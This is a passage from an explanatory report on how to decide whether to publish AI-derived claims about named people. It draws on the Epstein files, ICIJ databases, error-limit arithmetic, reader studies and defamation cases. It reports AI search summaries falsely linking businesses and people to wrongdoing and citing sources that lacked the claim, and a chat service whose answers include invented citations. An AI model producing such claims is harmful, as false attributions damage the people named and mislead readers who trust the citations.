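| People with at least one false claim | 41 of 300 drawn at random, or 14% (10%–18%) |
| Unsettled claims | 18 of the 618 drawn, with the error rates if all were false and if all were sound |
| Agreement between checkers | Kappa of 0.74 for "supported or not", on 150 claims that two people checked |
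| Accuracy of any automatic judge | Catches 85% of false claims and clears 95% of sound ones, measured on 200 of each from this output |
| Recall | 69% (55%–80%), for pairs that share a document |

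## Deciding what may be published about named people

An audit may find that 15% of a system's acquaintance claims are false, but it can't show whether a team should publish the claims. That depends on how badly a false claim hurts the person it names and how much the public loses when a true one goes unpublished.

### Setting an error limit

Suppose that withholding a true claim does one unit of harm and publishing a false claim does *k* units. If a share *e* of the claims in a group are false, publishing one of them has an expected cost of *e* × *k*, and withholding it has an expected cost of 1 − *e*. Publishing costs less when

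*e* < 1 / (1 + *k*)

The right-hand side is the error limit. If publishing a false claim is 19 times as bad as withholding a true one, the limit is 1/20, or 5%. The table applies the rule to the invented audit of a million claims, with harm ratios chosen for illustration.

| Claim | False in the audit | Assumed harm ratio (*k*) | Error limit | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-mention | 1% | 19 | 5% | 99 |
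| Acquaintance | 15% | 49 | 2% | 5.7 |
| Joint wrongdoing | 35% | 199 | 0.5% | 1.9 |

On these assumptions, the team could publish the co-mentions and should hold back the rest. Publishing all 5,000 claims of joint wrongdoing would release 1,750 false ones, for a total harm of 1,750 × 199 = 348,250 units. Withholding them would leave out 3,250 true ones, for a total harm of 3,250 units.

The limit depends heavily on *k*, which nobody can measure. For accusations, it would be 10% if *k* were 9 and 0.1% if *k* were 999. The last column requires no guess, because it gives the value of *k* at which publishing and withholding do equal expected harm, (1 − *e*)/*e*. When 35% of accusations are false, publishing them is justified only if a false accusation is less than 1.9 times as bad as a missed true one. Few people would accept that, so the exact value of *k* hardly matters.

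The decision is closer for co-mentions. Their break-even ratio is 99, but it drops to 27 at the upper end of the audit's interval, an error rate of 3.6%. In files about a sex offender, some people would consider naming the wrong man more than 27 times as bad as leaving out the right one. A team should use the upper end of the interval, because otherwise a bad system could pass a small audit by luck.

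Checking claims by hand before publication is a third option. Suppose a checker passes every sound accusation and catches 96% of the false ones. That leaves 70 false claims among 3,320, or 2.1%, still four times the limit. A second checker who caught 96% of those would leave about three, or 0.09%. But this assumes the two checkers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same misleading page.

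The team should apply the limit to the smallest groups it has measured, such as claims that identify someone by surname and initial alone. It should also cap the number of false claims, since 5,000 published accusations with an error rate of 0.5% would still include 25 false ones.

### Private leads and published claims

One reason for caution is that readers benefit from a published claim, while the person it wrongly names is harmed. Another is that a team can publish a withheld claim later but can't fully take back a false one. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over AI-written search summaries that said the state was suing it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the company alleges that a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained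 that the statements were false.

Investigators, on the other hand, have a good argument for tolerating more false leads, because each one wastes only the time it takes to read a page. If missing a real tie is 50 times as bad as reading a false lead, *k* is 0.02 and the limit is 98%, so a lead with a 49 in 50 chance of being false would still be just worth reading.

A system that hid every claim resting on initials would hide leads like one that the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, describes. A BBC listener searched the Epstein files for initials, shortened names and place references, and sent the newsroom an email she had found. The email led to a report that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to have shared confidential documents with Epstein while he was a trade envoy. Police arrested Mountbatten-Windsor in February 2026 on suspicion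 of misconduct in public office.

So one system can serve both purposes if it keeps weak claims as leads and shows them only to people who will check them. But a private list of leads can still harm people. A bank or employer that screens names against it can refuse someone a loan or a job without publishing anything. Leads used for screening therefore need the same limits as published claims.

### How newsrooms and databases handle names

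The *New York Times* built an AI agent that answers reporters' questions about the Epstein files with citations and accounts for duplicates. The newspaper's Online Journalism Awards entry, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, describes the output as "leads, not facts". Journalists check every quotation or finding against the primary evidence before publication, and DW reports that they examined each mention in context. These checks catch overstated relationships but can't recover those the tools missed. The award entry gives no error rate for the tools.

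The Reuters Institute explains that reporters may also compare an email with flight logs or other records to find out whether a meeting took place. George Zornick, an editor at the *Guardian*, told the institute that anyone reporting an association with Epstein must be very precise about the nature of the relationship and what is unknown.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) publishes records of hundreds of thousands of offshore companies, so it can't check every entry this way. A notice on its *Offshore Leaks Database* states that inclusion does not imply improper conduct, that many people have the same or similar names, and that users should confirm identities from addresses or other details. ICIJ also asks people to report errors.

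ICIJ's handling of identities probably protects people more than the notice does. ICIJ accepted duplicates and left most records with similar names unmerged, adding visible links between them so that users have to decide whether they match. It did merge shareholder and beneficiary records in the Panama Papers, which had no identification numbers, if both name and address agreed. That rule could still combine a father and son who share both. ICIJ also had to correct wrong address connections the day after it released the Panama Papers data in 2016.

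On the epstein-data site, the *Epstein Files Research Database* instructions require AI agents searching the site's documents to separate documented facts, credible allegations and open questions. For living people, agents should use phrases such as "is mentioned in" and should not imply relationships beyond what the cited records directly support. Agents can check a citation by retrieving the exact page behind it.

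These are good rules, but an example in the same instructions undermines them. Agents may propose new links for the site's knowledge graph, and the sample proposal connects Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell as "associated_with" on the evidence "Named together in deposition". That association is real, but being named together doesn't establish it. The 12 permitted relationship types include no label for co-mention, so an agent that follows the example would record people as associated just because they are named together. To test the instructions, a team could give the same pairs of unrelated people to several agents, some with the instructions and some without, and compare how many false links they propose.

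The site also offers AI reconstructions of 107,000 redacted names and other details. It warns that redactions often protect victims and uncharged people, and tells agents to write "AI analysis suggests" before a reconstructed name. That wording discloses the uncertainty, but readers still see the name.

Epstein Files, a free chat site, promises that every claim in its answers has a citation, but its own list of known failures includes invented citations. Nobody reviews the answers before users see them. The *Times* uses similar technology, but its reporters read the source before publishing a claim.

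### Whether readers heed notices and check citations

No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers of a database like ICIJ's heed the notice that being listed does not imply wrongdoing. A critic quoted by International Adviser doubted the notice would be enough and expected the database's release to prompt unjustified questions from tax authorities, but offered no data.

In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues showed people headlines about strangers. Readers thought worse of a person when the headline only asked whether that person was linked to wrongdoing and, to a lesser degree, when it denied the link. A general notice differs from a headline about one person, so the result suggests only that readers may keep a bad impression after reading a disclaimer.

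In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, so a citation can reassure readers who never open it. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but since participants chose whether to check, we can't tell whether checking lowered their trust or distrust led them to check.

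Most readers probably don't open the sources behind an AI summary. PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be "blindly trusted"* cites a 2025 Pew Research finding that Google users are much less likely to click a source offered in an AI Overview. In Pew's browsing records from 900 US adults, people clicked a link inside the summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many of those searches were for trivial facts, and readers may take more care over an accusation. But a publisher who relies on readers to catch errors should first measure how many open the source.

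### What the law requires

None of the laws below sets an acceptable error rate. They differ in whom they cover and what a publisher must do about a mistake.

TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared only people's first and last names with a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others under sanctions, and flagged "potential" matches. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such a flag. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that, of 8,185 people with these flags, only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue in federal court over the flags' accuracy. The flags on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files. The Court rejected the argument that calling someone a "potential match" was harmless because the phrase was literally accurate. It didn't decide how accurate matching must be, and its ruling doesn't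 make internal errors lawful.

The duty of accuracy in that case comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that compile consumer reports for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or housing to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The Act doesn't require perfection. It doesn't normally cover a newspaper or a public archive, but it could well cover a firm that sold AI-written dossiers to employers. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that matching by name alone does not meet the standard. It withdrew that advice in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but the Act did not change.

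The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is broader. Under its accuracy principle, organisations must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that is inaccurate for the purpose it is used for. People can also demand corrections. The principle doesn't prevent an archive from accurately recording that someone made an allegation. The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal use or to data about the dead, and member states must provide exemptions for journalism where these are needed to protect free expression.

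In the defamation case *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Google's AI summaries allegedly named the company as a defendant in a Minnesota case that was really against other solar firms. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) describes the allegation. The company says that none of the sources Google cited contained the claim. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. No ruling on the merits has been reported since, so the case does not yet require anything of publishers.

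Another US case has gone further. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) covers a suit by Jimmy Keene, a former FBI informant who helped investigate a suspected serial killer. Google's summaries described Keene as serving life for three murders and cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claim. In September 2026 a federal judge let most of the suit proceed. The judge rejected Google's argument that users could easily check the link, because many would see no reason to. Keene disputes that a disclaimer appeared, and the judge did not consider it, so the effect of a disclaimer remains undecided. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist who used ChatGPT had seen several warnings and knew that it invented things.

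In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich considered Google summaries that confused a publishing house with firms accused of running subscription traps. In May it barred Google from stating that the publisher "is associated with the companies" (translated by PPC Land, 2026), a connection none of the linked pages made. The court held that the chance to check the links did not excuse the claim, and compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page.

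The court also assigned the burden of proof according to how damaging a claim was. Google had to produce evidence that several serious accusations were true, and it failed. The court judged it less damaging to say that the publisher worked with a debt collector, so the publisher had to show that this claim was false. It hadn't done so, and the court let the claim stand. This resembles setting a stricter error limit for more harmful claims.

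Another part of the ruling is more lenient than the reader scoring described earlier. The court would ban an unstated factual claim only if readers were bound to infer it, so wording that misleads 62 of 100 readers could still be lawful.

The Munich ruling is preliminary, and Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) notes that it can be appealed. Days later, a Berlin court refused to treat AI search summaries as Google's own commercial statements, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other sites. That case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so the decisions don't directly conflict, but Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) concludes that the question is still unsettled in Germany.

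### Testing the page with users

Since notices and links may not protect anyone, a team should test what readers conclude from the page itself. The table illustrates four choices with the invented people from earlier examples.

| Choice | Without it | With it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the passage | A link to the letter | The letter's sentence beside the claim | How many readers notice a claim the passage doesn't support |
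| Show the type of document | "Marsh and Orr appear in 12 documents" | "12 issues of a club newsletter, each listing all members" | How many infer that the two had contact |
| Use the source's words | "Marsh was an associate of Orr" | "Orr wrote that he met Marsh once, at a trade fair" | The level of claim strength that readers infer |
| Leave identity unresolved | "Richard Voss interpreted" | "R. Voss (not identified) interpreted" | How many name Richard as the interpreter |

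Turning each feature on or off gives 16 versions of the page. If 100 people see each version, 800 see the page with a given feature and 800 without it, which is enough to estimate the feature's effect to within about 5 percentage points. The team can show the ICIJ-style notice to a random half of each group and ask everyone how likely it is that Marsh did something wrong. It should also record who opens the source.

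Each choice seems likely to help, but each could backfire. Gianna Grün, head of data journalism at DW, says the number of mentions means little unless readers know whether a name comes from a newsletter, a direct exchange or someone else's remark. A label such as "newsletter" provides that information if the system classified the document correctly. Quoting an allegation in full may make it more memorable than a dry summary would. And if Richard is the only Voss with a page on the site, readers may decide that "R. Voss" is him anyway. The tests should measure what readers believe, because people may say they like a feature that misleads them.

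A correction process needs a different test, because it has to work for the person named. The team can plant errors about invented people, report them as those people would, and measure how long each correction takes and whether the claim returns under a different search, as it did for Ashley MacIsaac. Google's handling of complaints in these lawsuits shows what to look for. Keene says he complained three times and received an apology each time. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* reports that Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success. The Munich publisher complained on 2 February 2026 and was told to use an online form. It still found a similar summary on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February.

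A correction must also reach copies people have already downloaded. ICIJ lets anyone download its data, so a fix on its website leaves older copies unchanged unless their users download the new version. Each release should have a version number and a list of withdrawn claims, and the software should keep that list so that the next run doesn't recreate those claims.

Marsh should have to state on the form which claim she disputes, but not prove that she never knew Orr, which may be impossible. A reviewer should then read the cited pages and decide whether they support the claim. The Munich court expected much the same of Google once the publisher had complained, noting that Google could compare its summary with the source pages without contacting their authors.
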